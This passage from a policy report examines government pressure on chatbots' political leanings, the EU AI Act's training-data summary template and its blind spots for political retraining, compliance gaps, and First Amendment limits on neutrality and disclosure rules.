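The opposite danger is that officials use the rules to push a model towards their own politics. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause left less room for political pressure than the drafts, though an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor". A government that calls its preferred answers neutral creates the same problem as an owner who does so, but it can also use a contract to enforce those answers.

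### The European training summary

European law requires disclosure but does not require political neutrality. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. Companies must list large public datasets, name the websites that supplied most of the scraped text, and disclose whether they used customers' data or text generated by other models. If they train the model further on data that would change the summary, they must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

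The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the EU market before the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If xAI offered Grok 4 in the EU at its launch in July 2025, it could legally wait until then to publish a summary for the model, which Musk advertised during the dispute.

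Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* states that SpaceXAI's first summary covers Grok 4.5. The summary reports sources in all six of the template's categories and puts the model in the largest size band for text, images, audio and video. The text band starts at 10 trillion tokens, so it would also include Llama 4's two models, which have 22 and 40 trillion. SpaceXAI dated the summary 8 July 2026, six days before the model reached the EU market, and updated it on 12 August for Grok 4.6.

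Anyone who compares these two versions can learn that Grok 4.6 has new weights, that it descends from Grok 4.5, and when it went on sale. In June 2025, outsiders could not establish even that much about Musk's promised update. But the template does not require companies to disclose the exact mix of data, and the data behind a political change can be a tiny share of the total. For example, a company that used 5 trillion tokens of text from public datasets would have to name only the datasets that each made up more than 3% of that total, or 150 billion tokens. IdeoINST has about 12,000 political answers of perhaps 130 tokens each, or about 1.6 million tokens, so it would have to be more than 90,000 times as large before the company had to name it.

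The template also doesn't clearly cover Musk's plan to have Grok rewrite the corpus. Companies must report synthetic training data and the model that wrote it, but not the use of AI "to clean or enrich data". The Commission's examples of cleaning and enriching are modest, such as adding descriptions to images. A document whose claims Grok has rewritten looks much more like synthetic data, though a company could still argue that it had only cleaned the text. Even a full report would name Grok as the writer without listing the claims Grok had removed.

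| Change | What a federal buyer could learn | What the EU summary would show |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The wording, if the agency asks | Nothing |
| Retrieval | Its effect, through tests of the deployed system | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it |
| Fine-tuning on political answers | An outline of the training, if the agency asks; its effect, through tests | That the company trained the model further, with a general description of the data |
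| Rules for human raters | An outline, if the agency asks | That people produced some of the data, but not their instructions |
| Rewritten corpus | An outline of pretraining, if the agency asks | Probably that the data included synthetic text, and which model wrote it |

The public could not reliably learn from either system that new weights had changed a chatbot's politics. The European summary is better evidence that training took place, and the American rules give officials a better chance to measure its effect. Someone could learn more by comparing political tests from before and after a European update than from the tests or the update's date alone.

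The summary rule also depends on companies complying with it. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, found vague answers and gaps. OpenAI, for instance, had published a summary for one version of GPT-5.6 but not for another. AIAL's later *GPAI Training Transparency* counts 80 summaries and cites a report that the AI Office is investigating compliance. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that people who work with a developer can also report violations confidentially. An employee could use that channel to report that a summary omitted a rewritten corpus, but a political slant that the company had reported correctly would not violate the summary rule.

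### First Amendment limits

A law requiring every chatbot in the United States to be neutral would face a serious constitutional challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws on how social networks moderate posts, the Supreme Court's majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. It is less settled whether a chatbot's answers count as its developer's speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they are speech, at an early stage of a case against the company Character.AI. A developer who deliberately trains a model towards a viewpoint has a stronger claim to protection than one whose model picked it up by accident, so Musk's announcements could help him in court.

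The government has more freedom when it buys a product for its own staff, since it need not pay for answers it considers biased. But in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make groups that received its AIDS funding adopt its views on prostitution. By analogy, an agency can probably set terms for the chatbot it buys but not for what the same company's chatbot tells the public. Retraining makes this boundary hard to keep. A vendor can meet federal terms with a special system prompt and leave the public product unchanged, but if it retrains the weights that both products share, the government contract also changes the answers the public receives.

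Disclosure rules are easier to defend than neutrality rules, because courts have long allowed the government to require factual statements from businesses in some settings. Even so, xAI sued to block a California law that has required developers since 1 January 2026 to publish high-level summaries of their training data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the complaint, in which the company argues that the law forces it to speak and to give up trade secrets. A duty to label a model "right-leaning" would be more vulnerable than a duty to state which datasets a company used, because the datasets are a matter of fact while the label depends on a contested choice of test. If lawmakers want users to know about political retraining, a rule would be easier to defend if it required companies to disclose the date of the change,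 the stage of training and the old and new answers to a published set of questions.
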